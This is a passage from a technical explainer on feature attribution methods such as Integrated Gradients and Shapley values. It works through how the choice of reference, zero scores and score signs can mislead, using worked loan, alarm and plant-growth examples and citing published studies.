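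The drawback is that evenly drawn values may be very rare in practice. Large capital gains are one example, and they produced the score of −0.79 in Merrick and Taly's income example. The model's average output was 0.82 for evenly drawn references and 0.24 for real people, and its output for the person examined was about 0.06. The scores therefore had to add up to about −0.76, and the score for capital gains alone was larger than that total drop.

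This pattern appears in only a small part of the real data. For 4.4% of the dataset, the model was almost certain of a high income, and capital gains scored −0.70 with that group as the reference. Drawing reference values evenly made the comparison with these few unusual people account for almost the whole explanation.

One extreme case can also set the range. Suppose incomes in the loan data start at 0 and one applicant earns a million. Incomes drawn evenly from that range average 500,000, so our applicant, who earns 50,000, scores 2 × (5 − 50) = −90 for income, compared with −2 against the average applicant.

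### Can a test pick the best reference?

A common test of attributions removes the features with the highest scores and measures how much worse the model performs. Haug and colleagues used it to compare references on five tabular datasets with four attribution methods, replacing the top features with random noise. Uniformly drawn values and most-distant cases often did little or no better than a random choice. Constant values, blurring, noise centred on the case and averages over training data generally did well, but no reference was best everywhere.

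The results for photographs were different. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, uniform random noise was among the best references in a similar test. Blurred references also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them.

This last result points to a problem with the test. Removing a feature means giving it a substitute value, so the test needs a reference of its own. In the loan example, replacing the applicant's income with 0 lowers the rating by 10, and replacing their late payments with 0 raises it by 3, which matches the scores of +10 and −3 from the zero input. Replacing income with the average raises the rating by 2, and replacing late payments with the average lowers it by 3, which matches the scores of −2 and +3 from the average applicant. Each version of the test therefore confirms the scores computed from the same reference.

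*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024; posted December 2025) found the same dependence in image classifiers. It used a test called Deletion, which replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how quickly the output falls. In tests of more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, the ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on what replaced the removed pixels.

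They also prove that the best method depends on the substitute even for a linear model. If the substitute is 0, removing a pixel lowers the output by its weight times its value, so Integrated Gradients and other methods that rank pixels by this product are among the best. If the test adds random noise to the pixel instead, the average change depends only on the weight, and the best methods are based on the model's slope. The best method can therefore change even when the model and the scores stay the same.

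A related test, Insertion, starts with an image made entirely of substitute values and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. Picard and colleagues argue that methods do well on this test mainly by quickly making the image resemble the training data again, so the stability of the rankings is weak evidence that they are right.

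Two sets of scores can also both pass a test and still disagree. Stiller and colleagues checked how well their scores predicted the fluid model's output when random groups of patches were absent, using the same reference for each check as for the scores. On the finest grid, the scores accounted for a median of 95% of the variation with the zero reference and 98.5% with the average permeability. The two sets of scores are almost unrelated, but each describes the model well relative to its own reference.

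Judging attribution maps by eye is no safer. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a classifier of handwritten digits trained on images in which the brightness of the top left corner reveals the digit. An edge detector, which does not use the classifier, produces maps that trace the digits and look convincing. Expected gradients highlights the corner, which the classifier relies on.

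### References inside a network

Picard and colleagues wanted substitute values that remove information without moving the image too far from the training data. None of the existing options they tested did this. The more information a substitute removed, the further it moved the image from that data. Classifiers also made confident predictions for most of the supposedly blank images.

Filling a deleted region with realistic content does not make the reference neutral. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in the deleted background, it may well add more snow, which leaves the classifier's evidence in the image.

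The researchers concluded that an image can only be blank for a particular model. They used optimisation to create images that bring the values in a network's last hidden layer as close to 0 as possible. These images looked very different across models and offered a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data. But the final layer usually adds a constant for each class, even when all its inputs are 0. Those constants decide the output for the blank image and may favour some classes over others.

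Researchers who study a network's internal units (the numbers it computes between input and output) also face the problem of choosing a substitute. To measure what a unit contributes, they replace its value and see how the output changes. Common substitutes are 0, the unit's mean, and its value for another input chosen at random (resampling).

These substitutes can give scores with different signs. Suppose a unit's value is 4 for half of all inputs and 6 for the other half, and the rest of the network outputs the distance between this value and 5. The output is then 1 for every input. The table shows the unit's score when its value is 6.

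| Substitute | Output with the substitute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Mean value, 5 | 0 | +1 |
| Resampled value, 4 or 6 | 1 | 0 |

Zero is a natural reference for a unit that is off for most inputs, since many networks have units whose value is exactly 0 when they are inactive. The unit in this example is never off, so setting it to 0 puts the network in a state it never reaches in practice. The unit never takes its mean value either. Only resampling uses values the unit actually takes, and its score is 0 because the output is the same for both values.

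Resampling can mislead when units depend on each other. Suppose two units are always equal, both 4 or both 6, and the network outputs the distance between them. The output is always 0. If we resample only one of them, the units differ by 2 half the time, and the average output rises to 1. The resampled unit therefore scores −1, even though the units never differ without resampling. Interventional scores have the same weakness when input features are correlated.

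Setting a layer to its mean also does not set the next layer to its mean. In the table, setting the unit to its mean gives an output of 0, but the average output is 1. So if an analyst uses the mean as the reference in every layer, the scores in one layer will not add up to the change in the next.

### Inputs with a neutral output

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, starts from a neutral output rather than a blank input. The neutral output is the best constant prediction for someone who knows nothing about the individual case. This is the average outcome for a model that predicts a quantity, and the overall share of each class for a classifier. The scores then explain why the model's output differs from this constant prediction.

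The average input usually doesn't meet this definition when the model is nonlinear. Hentschel uses the model $(x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term averages 2 and the second averages 0, so the average output is 2. At the average input, (0, 0), the output is only 1. Scores computed against the average input therefore explain the difference from 1 rather than from the neutral output of 2.

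Many inputs have an output of 2, including (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 1). Hentschel's method gives the most weight to real cases whose outputs are close to neutral, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the average output is exactly neutral. It computes Integrated Gradients from each of these cases and averages the results. For a case at (0, 0), the references compare as follows.

| Reference | Reference output | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
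|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All the data (expected gradients) | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cases with a neutral output | 2 | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

The last two references give the same total but divide it differently among the features. The neutral cases have an average $x_2$ of 0.44, compared with 0 in the full data. If a case's $x_2$ is between these values, that feature gets a positive score against the full data and a negative score against the neutral cases.

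Choosing a reference with a neutral output fixes the sum of the scores but not their signs. In the loan model, the average rating is 6. An applicant with an income of 30,000 and no late payments gets this rating, and so does one with an income of 90,000 and four late payments. Our applicant scores +4 for income and −3 for late payments when compared with the first, but −8 and +9 when compared with the second. Both pairs add up to +1. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* that references can be neutral for a network and still produce very different attributions. Averaging over many neutral cases avoids relying on one arbitrary applicant, but the signs then depend on which neutral cases are common in the data.

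In practice, the choice of reference may make little difference to the overall ranking of features. Hentschel trained a neural network to predict the logarithm of house prices in Ames, Iowa, using half of a dataset of 2,930 sales. The neutral prediction was 12.014, or about $165,000. The model's output for a house with average features was 11.948, about 6% lower in dollars. Even so, the features' mean absolute scores (their average size, ignoring sign) under the neutral reference had a correlation of at least 0.995 with those under each alternative.

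Individual houses showed more disagreement. In roughly 17–20% of houses, the feature with the largest score under the neutral reference differed from the one under the average house or expected gradients. Hentschel does not count changes of sign. But completeness guarantees that the total changes sign between the neutral and average-house references for houses with predictions between 11.948 (the average house) and 12.014 (the neutral prediction).

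The results for a classifier of small handwritten digits were similar. The average image, expected gradients and the neutral reference gave almost the same overall ranking of pixels, with correlations of about 0.99, while the ranking from a black image had a correlation of only about 0.75 with the one from the neutral reference. For individual digits, however, the most important pixel under the neutral reference matched the one from the average image only 59% of the time, and the one from expected gradients 55% of the time. The classifier is right 98.1% of the time and usually confident, so few real images are neutral, with a probability of about one tenth for every digit, and the reference images are neutral mainly on average.

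Even the neutral output depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. The best constant prediction is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. The scale also matters, since averaging the logarithms of house prices and converting back gives a lower neutral price than averaging the prices themselves.

For classifiers, Morasso and colleagues instead place the neutral reference on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class, and search the boundary for a suitable reference for each case. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, and a model gives an applicant a 30% risk of default. The applicant's scores add up to an increase in risk from Hentschel's neutral prediction of 10%, but a decrease from a decision boundary of 50%.

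### Choosing a question instead

Merrick and Taly choose a reference to fit the question being asked instead of looking for a neutral one. They draw on psychology research finding that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. An explanation then answers a question of the form "why this output rather than that one?", and the second half of the question determines the reference. For example, if a student asks why an essay got a B+, Merrick and Taly suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all the essays.

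The researchers apply this idea to a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, trained on data from the lender Lending Club. The model gives one high-income borrower a default risk of 0.28, which leads to rejection under the cutoff they assume. They score this borrower first against all applicants, then against only the accepted ones. A positive score means a higher risk of default.

| | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
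|---|---|---|
| Reference output | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | +0.10 | +0.11 |
| Address | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| Credit rating | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | +0.03 |

When the borrower is compared with all applicants, credit rating, income and debt score 0 and seem irrelevant, but all three raise the risk when the comparison is with accepted applicants. This change lowers the reference output by 0.09, so completeness requires the scores to rise by the same total. The informative part is how the features share that increase, and these three receive 0.07 of it.

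The essay example suggests a closer comparison. The accepted applicants have an average risk of 0.05, so many of them are probably much safer than the cutoff requires. A borrower who wants to know why they were narrowly rejected might learn more from a comparison with applicants who only just qualified.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that Shapley values give good answers to contrastive questions. With the full data as the reference, the question is why the model gave this output rather than the average one. But there may be no case with the average output. In the hiring model that recommends every man and no woman, the average is 0.9, but every applicant gets either 0 or 1, so nobody who understood the model would expect an output of 0.9.

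Choosing specific references, such as accepted applicants, avoids this problem, but interventional scores can still rely on unrealistic combinations of features, which Kumar and colleagues also criticise. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on such combinations, so that the scores look fair.

Another objection is to averaging over all the orders in which features can switch. Each step in each order is a small contrast, and people usually care about some contrasts more than others. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people tend to explain its long wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary.

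Shapley values split the credit between the temperature and the two mutations. Suppose the output is 1 for long wings and 0 otherwise, and the reference beetle has neither mutation and lives at the wrong temperature. The temperature completes the conditions for long wings in four of the six orders in which the three factors can be added, so it scores 2/3, and each mutation scores 1/6. A better-chosen reference partly answers the objection. If the reference beetle has both mutations and differs only in temperature, the temperature scores 1 and the mutations score 0.

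Kumar and colleagues also object that the scores do not correspond to specific actions, even when the reference has a desirable outcome. Each score is an average of contrasts, and changing only that feature to its reference value is just one of them. In the model $x_1 x_2$, with a case of (1, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), each feature scores ½, but changing either feature alone from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1. A well-chosen reference makes the comparison relevant, but a rejected borrower still cannot learn from the scores what would happen if they changed one thing.

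Hentschel agrees with the contrastive approach that accepted applications are the natural reference for a borrower who asks why the bank rejected them. However, Hentschel calls such questions "contextual", because they add information to the benchmark, and calls the comparison with the neutral prediction "canonical". Merrick and Taly give no question this special status.

A standard question would give two analysts with the same model and data the same neutral prediction, and neither could pick a reference to get a preferred result. But the neutral prediction depends on a population that somebody selected. If a bank builds its training data so that half the borrowers defaulted, the neutral risk becomes 50% instead of 10%, and an applicant with a 30% risk moves from above neutral to below it.

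The two positions therefore differ on what to report when nobody has asked a specific question. Hentschel considers the difference from the neutral prediction the natural default, while Merrick and Taly think someone still has to decide what to compare the case with.

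## Does a score of zero mean that a feature had no effect?

The rejected Lending Club borrower's income scored 0 when compared with all applicants and +0.02 when compared with only the accepted ones. The model was the same both times, so the score of 0 can't mean the model ignored income.

### The rule works in one direction

A feature that the model ignores, such as shoe size in the loan model, scores 0 under both Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values. But a feature that the model uses can also score 0.

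Merrick and Taly prove the rule for interventional Shapley values with any reference distribution. An unrepresentative background sample can therefore distort the scores of features that the model uses, but it cannot give an ignored feature a nonzero score. (Conditional Shapley values break the rule, as lifting did in the hiring example.)

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove two similar results in *Null importance*. Their lemma for Integrated Gradients requires only that the feature has no effect along the line from the reference to the case. The slope for that feature is then 0 there, so the score is 0 too. But the feature may still matter elsewhere. For example, the output of the earlier model equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 1. With a reference of 2 and a case of 3, the score is 0, although lowering $x$ below 1 would lower the output.

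The other lemma concerns causal Shapley values, which fill in the absent features with the values they would take if somebody set the known ones. For example, if higher income leads to fewer late payments, setting an applicant's income also changes their expected number of late payments. A feature scores 0 if setting it never changes the model's expected output, whichever other features are already set.

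A feature can get a nonzero score even if setting it alone does not change the expected output. Suppose the price change averages 0 and does not depend on how many shares the investor holds. Setting the number of shares alone leaves the expected profit at 0, but once the price change is known, the number of shares affects the profit, so it can get a nonzero score.

The converse of each lemma is false, because positive and negative effects can average to 0. Raskutti and colleagues do not claim that such cancellation is common. For causal Shapley values, they know of no general condition that rules it out and no evidence that it happens often.

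A nonzero score is therefore better evidence than a zero. Under Integrated Gradients or interventional Shapley values, an exact nonzero score proves that the model's output depends on the feature somewhere among the inputs compared.

### No effect on what?

"No effect" can mean several things. Raskutti and colleagues use the term "null importance" for a precise definition of what makes a feature irrelevant. The definition can refer to the model's formula, the information in the data, the accuracy of predictions, or cause and effect in the world.

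A version of one of their examples shows how these meanings differ. Suppose a bank records each applicant's income twice, once from a tax return and once from payslips, and the two figures always agree. Its model uses the average of the two, so both features are relevant to the model. But neither adds any information once the other is known, so the bank could drop either one and train an equally accurate model. We also cannot tell from the model's formula whether a pay rise would make an applicant more likely to repay.

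Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values score each input by how the model's formula uses it. If the applicant's income differs from the reference, both copies get nonzero scores. These scores don't mean that the bank needs both documents, since both state the same income.

The slope at the case also describes the formula, but only for tiny changes. Raskutti and colleagues explained a classifier's outputs for ten images of the digit 0. For the images it classified correctly, the slopes were close to 0 because the classifier was so confident that small changes to a pixel barely changed its output. Integrated Gradients still included large slopes at points between the reference and the image.

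### Four ways to get a misleading zero

A feature scores 0 against a single reference input whenever its value equals the reference value, no matter how much the model relies on that feature. The patient with a fatal blood sugar of 0 was an example of this.

A zero can also arise because slopes cancel along the path. Suppose a model's output is $x^2$, where $x$ is how many degrees a patient's temperature is above normal. The reference is one degree below normal and the patient is one degree above, so the output is 1 for both. Along the line from −1 to 1, the slope $2x$ rises from −2 to 2 and averages 0:

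$$\mathrm{IG} = (1-(-1)) \times \int_0^1 2(-1+2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2 \times 0 = 0$$

The slope at the patient's temperature is 2, so a slightly higher fever would raise the output. Shapley values also give 0, because with only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the whole change in output, which is 0 here.

With more features, one method can give a zero where the other does not. An example is the model $x_1^2 x_2$, with a reference of (−1, 0) and a case of (1, 1). Switching $x_1$ from −1 to 1 never changes $x_1^2$, so the Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0 and $x_2$ gets the whole increase of 1. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 2/3 and $x_2$ only 1/3. The slope in $x_1$ is negative on the first half of the line and positive on the second, but the positive slopes are larger because $x_2$ grows along the line.

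A feature's Shapley value can also be 0 because its contributions to different coalitions, the sets of features already switched to the case's values, cancel out. Suppose the investor again holds two shares and the price rises by 1, but the reference is somebody with no shares when the price falls by 1. Switching the number of shares first lowers the profit by 2, while switching it after the price change raises the profit by 2. The shares' average contribution is 0, and the price change gets the whole profit of 2, even though the investor would have made nothing without the shares.

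Finally, scores can cancel over references. The bike-rental model from Merrick and Taly predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on a day in May, compared with an average of 151 over the background data. The hour of day scored only 3, while temperature scored 47. But when the researchers compared this case with one reference at a time, the hour had the largest score in absolute terms against over 60% of the references. They then grouped the references that led to similar scores:

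| Share of the references | Average prediction for the group | Score for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 |
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 |
| All | 151 | +3 |

The group that averages 28 rentals probably consists mostly of night hours, and the group that averages 375 is probably mostly rush hours. People rent more bikes at 9 p.m. than in the middle of the night but fewer than at rush hour, and these differences almost cancel in this dataset. The group averages imply that the hour's scores have an average absolute value of at least 95.

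The confidence interval does not reveal this problem because it describes only the average. With the full test set, the interval for the hour's score was narrow and close to 0, but the individual scores varied widely. The wide interval from 100 references implies that their standard deviation was about 130 rentals. Merrick and Taly recommend plotting the scores against individual references, or at least checking their spread, before relying on the average.

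### A clinical study that read zero as "no effect"

Medical researchers have relied on scores near zero to judge who should be allowed into a clinical trial. Liu and colleagues built Trial Pathfinder, a tool that uses patients' health records to simulate trials of lung cancer treatments under different eligibility criteria. They used the scores to explain the hazard ratio, which compares the death rate of treated patients with that of a comparison group. A lower ratio means the treatment looks more effective. Each criterion's score was its average contribution to the hazard ratio over all combinations of the other criteria, as *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes.

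Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote the study's conclusion that criteria with scores near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio". They dispute it because a score of zero does not generally show that the output is insensitive to a feature. Their objection draws on a theorem about what such scores can show about a model's behaviour near a given case. The theorem may not apply directly to this study, because it assumes that a feature can take more than a few values, and a trial either applies a criterion or does not.

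But even a yes-or-no feature can score zero because its contributions to different coalitions cancel. Suppose a trial with no exclusions has a hazard ratio of 0.80. Excluding patients with poor kidney function lowers it to 0.75, excluding older patients lowers it to 0.70, and excluding both groups gives 0.75. The kidney criterion contributes −0.05 if it is added first and +0.05 if it is added second, which average to a score of 0. Yet in a trial that excludes both groups, dropping the kidney criterion would lower the hazard ratio from 0.75 to 0.70.

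It would be safer to simulate the trial again without the criterion, and Liu and colleagues did something similar for whole sets of criteria. When they relaxed the criteria, the number of eligible patients roughly doubled and the hazard ratio changed by only 0.05 on average. Published summaries disagree about the direction, since *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* says the ratio fell and *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* says it rose. Either way, the simulated result is better evidence about the relaxed trials than the near-zero scores are, though it does not show that each criterion had no effect.

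### When an irrelevant feature gets the largest score

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and their co-authors argue more broadly that Shapley values can be 0 for features that matter for an output and large for features that do not.

Their definition of relevance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the case's values guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

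In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) analyze a model with four yes-or-no features. We can think of it as a fault alarm that sounds if the power is on and exactly one of three sensors is triggered. In the case they explain, the power is on and no sensor is triggered, so the alarm is silent. The three quiet sensors guarantee silence whether the power is on or off, and no other minimal set of feature values does. The sensors are therefore relevant and the power is irrelevant.

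The Shapley values use a reference distribution in which all 16 combinations of the features are equally likely. The alarm sounds in three of them, so the reference output is 3/16. The table shows how much each feature changes the average output, depending on how many of the other features are already set to the case's values.

| Features already set | Contribution of the power | Average contribution of one sensor |
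|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3/16 | +1/16 |
| 1 | +1/4 | +1/24 |
| 2 | +1/4 | −1/12 |
| 3 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Shapley value (average) | +0.17 | −0.12 |

If no other feature is set, for example, turning the power on doubles the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8. If all three sensors are quiet, the power makes no difference. Each row is equally likely in a random order, so the Shapley value is the average of the four changes. The power gets a larger score than any of the relevant sensors, even though it is irrelevant.

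A relevant feature can also score 0, as in an example from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023). Suppose a lender checks the tax returns of self-employed applicants and the payslips of everyone else. Consider a self-employed applicant whose tax return and payslips are both good enough. Employment status is relevant because being self-employed with a good tax return guarantees approval, but neither fact does so alone.

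If all eight combinations of the three features are equally common, employment status scores 0. When only the payslip is known to be good, learning that the applicant is self-employed lowers the chance of approval from 3/4 to 1/2. When only the tax return is known to be good, the same information raises the chance from 3/4 to 1. These two contributions have equal weight, so they cancel. Employment status makes no difference in the other two coalitions.

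Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features to find out how common such results are. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. In 11.9%, a relevant feature scored 0 for at least one input, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest score.

These percentages include every function in which the problem affects at least one of the 16 inputs. The shares of inputs affected are at most about 10%, 4% and 0.2%. The functions also aren't a sample of trained models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often these problems occur in practice.

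Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for arbitrarily many features, but this does not show that they are common either. For nine features, they prove that a relevant feature can score 0 in at least 65,534 of the $2^{512}$ possible functions. They call their lower bounds fairly loose, so the true number may be much larger.

### Do the scores answer a different question?

One can reply that a Shapley value measures a feature's share of the difference from the reference output, not whether the feature guarantees an output. The alarm sounds in 3/16 of all combinations and is silent in this case, so the scores must add up to −3/16. Power being on makes an alarm more likely than average, and three quiet sensors make it less likely, so the signs are right for someone asking why the output is below average.

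The example does not break the one-way rule either. The model's output depends on the power, since the alarm never sounds when the power is off.

Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate an argument based on the signs, and answer that the power plays no role in keeping the output at 0 or in changing it to 1. But triggering a sensor would set off the alarm only because the power is on. Their definition leaves the power out because its value would not have to *change*, which is a narrower claim than that the power does not matter.

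Raskutti and colleagues argue that different notions of relevance are different questions, not competing estimates of one quantity. On that view, the alarm's scores and the logical definition can both be right.

The criticism still applies to some common claims about Shapley values. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an early paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that the scores would reflect any effect a feature might have on the output. The lender's use of employment status is a counterexample. The criticism also applies to the assumption that the feature with the largest score settled the decision.

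*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) shows that the problem also occurs in models whose outputs are not just yes or no. Its example model has two features and returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. In one version, when the first feature is 0, the model returns −2 if the second feature is 0 and 2 if it is 1. When both features are 1, the first feature alone guarantees the output. But if all four inputs are equally common, the first feature scores 0 and the second scores +0.5.

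These scores depend on the outputs −2 and 2, which the model gives only for inputs unlike this case. Similarly, the group A patient's scores changed when the formula for group C changed.

The logical definition can be uninformative when the output is a number. In the loan model, any change to income or late payments alone changes the rating, so both features are relevant for every applicant. To get a more informative answer, an analyst has to choose how close two ratings must be to count as the same, and which incomes and numbers of late payments are possible. Relevance then depends on those choices, much as a Shapley value depends on its reference.

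### Shapley values without negative scores

Marques-Silva and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but redefining $v(S)$, which is usually the model's average output when the features in $S$ have the case's values. In their version, $v(S)$ is 1 if fixing those features at those values guarantees the same output, or one close enough to it, and 0 otherwise. A feature gets credit only when adding it turns a set that doesn't guarantee such an output into one that does.

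In the alarm example, each of the three sensors now scores 1/3 and the power scores 0. In the lender example, the tax return scores 2/3, while the payslip and employment status score 1/6 each.

Adding a feature can never break a guarantee, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel out. A relevant feature always scores above 0 because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set. With exact calculation, a feature therefore scores 0 if and only if it had no effect, where "no effect" now means irrelevant in the logical sense.

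However, exact calculation is often impractical because it is hard to prove that a complex model's output cannot change. The researchers' prototype, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. It counts a set of features as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the case on those features has the same or a similar output. If the sample is small, few inputs will match, and a set may look sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample. The prototype also estimates the Shapley average from random orders, so it can miss the few coalitions in which a relevant feature matters.

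The researchers compared the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and the ordinary SHAP software for 20 handwritten digits and 50 cases from each of ten tabular datasets, using the same sampled inputs for both methods. They found essentially no correlation between the two rankings and take this as further evidence that SHAP is flawed. But two methods that measure different things could produce rankings this different even if both worked perfectly.

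The new scores also omit information that the ordinary ones provide. They add up to 1 for every case, so they are not in units of the model's output, and they are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

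## Does a positive score mean that raising the feature raises the output?

Suppose a model predicts the growth of a plant that grows best in cool weather. The model's output is $-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is the temperature in tens of degrees Celsius, so the output peaks at 10 °C. If the case is a day at 20 °C and the reference is a day at −10 °C, the outputs are −1 and −4, and temperature gets a score of +3. But the slope at 20 °C is −2, so a warmer day would lower the output.

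In a linear model too, a feature can have a positive score even though raising it would lower the output. The loan applicant's late payments score +3 against the average applicant, but one more late payment would lower the rating by 3.

Readers take a plus sign to mean at least three different things:

- The feature makes the output higher than it would be at the reference value.
- The output would rise if the feature rose.
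- The feature goes with higher outcomes in the data.

By definition, a positive score means that switching the feature from its reference value to its actual value raises the model's output. When features interact, this holds only on average over the orders in which they are switched. The score doesn't show whether raising the feature from its actual value would raise the output, because that depends on how the model behaves near the case. It also doesn't show whether the feature goes with higher real outcomes, because those aren't used to calculate it.

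### Two models with the same score

The straight line $x - 3$ gives the same outputs as the plant model, −4 and −1, at the two temperatures. Temperature therefore scores +3 in both models, although a warmer day raises the line's output and lowers the plant model's. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which model it came from.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for every method that satisfies completeness and a property they call linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and interventional Shapley values satisfy both properties. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that some reference values lie outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models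 is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the case and are piecewise linear farther away. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this last condition.

The proof constructs a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, where a feature's score is its function's value at the case minus the function's average over the reference. We first fix the function near the case, for example so that it rises with the feature. We then change the function outside that neighbourhood until its average gives the score we want. The same method works for a function that falls near the case, so a rising model and a falling model can have the same score. Two models can also be identical near the case and have different scores.

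The researchers conclude that a reader may do no better than random guessing. Suppose a reader's rule is to answer "falling" with probability $p$ on seeing a particular score. The rule is right about the falling model with probability $p$ and about the rising model with probability $1-p$. The two probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

This is a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that readers are wrong half the time about the models people actually train. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the properties in the theorem, and satisfying them limits what a reader can infer from their scores. Sarpong and Commey misstate the result when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties at once.

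### How often is the sign wrong?

Bilodeau and colleagues also study a family of models so simple that the theorem does not apply. One member is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. Let the case be $x = 1$, and let the reference be 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.64, so

$$\text{score} = (a - 1) - 0.64a = 0.36a - 1, \qquad \text{slope} = 2a - 1$$

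The slope is positive when $a$ is above 0.5, but the score is positive only when $a$ is above about 2.78. The signs disagree when $a$ is between these values, which happens in about 31% of draws. With $a = 1$, for example, the score is −0.64 and the slope is +1.

Going by the score's sign gives the wrong answer in about 31% of draws. That is better than a coin toss but almost the same as always answering "falling", because the score is negative in 99.7% of draws. The size of the score is far more useful here. A reader who knows the family can use it to solve for $a$ and get the slope exactly, which is impossible when the model could be almost anything.

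The general result for this family is that the signs disagree in at least a quarter of draws, for any power of $x$ from 2 upwards and a range of references. The proof requires the reference values to average 0, as ±0.8 do, but the stated result omits this condition.

To test trained models, the researchers used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of abalone, and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each, with different random seeds, and took 20 test cases. For each case, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's outputs. They then checked whether the scores could predict if the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

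SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, the slope at the case sometimes did much better, as did SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes at nearby inputs, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case. On images, all the methods did about as well as random guessing.

However, the test of direction predicts a rise whenever the score is above some threshold, without checking whether the feature is above or below its reference value. This rule fails even for a linear model, as the late payments example shows. With the mean as the reference, if a feature is below its mean as often as above it, the rule does no better than chance, although dividing the score by the feature's difference from the reference would give the exact weight. Integrated Gradients also generally did worse with the mean as the reference than with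 each feature's minimum. We would expect this if the rule were partly responsible, because no value in the data is below the minimum.

The experiments are therefore good evidence against treating a plus sign as advice to raise a feature, as some work cited by Bilodeau and colleagues does. They are weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about direction. This objection does not affect the sensitivity test, which uses only the size of the scores.

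A more recent experiment shows that a linear model's scores can lose information about direction that its weights contain. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, extracted features from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate parts. They trained a linear classifier to tell from these features whether a film review was positive. Then they raised each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured whether "wonderful" became a more likely next word relative to "awful".

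The classifier's weights predicted the direction of the change moderately well (rank correlation 0.41), but the signed scores from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which are identical for a linear model, did not (−0.05). Averaged over 2,000 reviews, each score is the weight times the gap between the feature's mean in those reviews and its mean in the 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the sign of the gap is mostly chance, and so is whether the score has the same sign as the weight. The weights were limited as predictors because they belong to the classifier, while the intervention was on GPT-2.

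### When does the sign give a direction?

In a linear model, a positive interventional score means the feature's weight is positive if the feature is above its reference value, and negative if it is below. This rule does not reliably hold for conditional scores. In the credit-card example, the number of cards had a weight of +1 and was above average, but its conditional score was −0.8.

Like the sign-flip rule, this reading works with a single reference input if the model is monotone in the feature (raising it never lowers the output, or never raises it, whatever the other features are). With background data, it also requires the case to be above all the reference values or below all of them. Suppose a model's risk output is the square of the number of late payments, and the background data are two people with 0 and 10. Somebody with 6 late payments is above the average of 5, and a seventh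 would raise the output, but the score is 36 − 50 = −14.

The way a score changes as its feature changes is a more reliable guide than the score's sign. If raising a feature never lowers the output, then raising it never lowers its interventional Shapley value. Each step in the calculation subtracts the output at a reference value from the output at the feature's actual value, with the other features held fixed. The reference value stays the same when the feature is raised, so none of these differences can fall. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) calls this property demand monotonicity and notes that Integrated Gradients lacks it.

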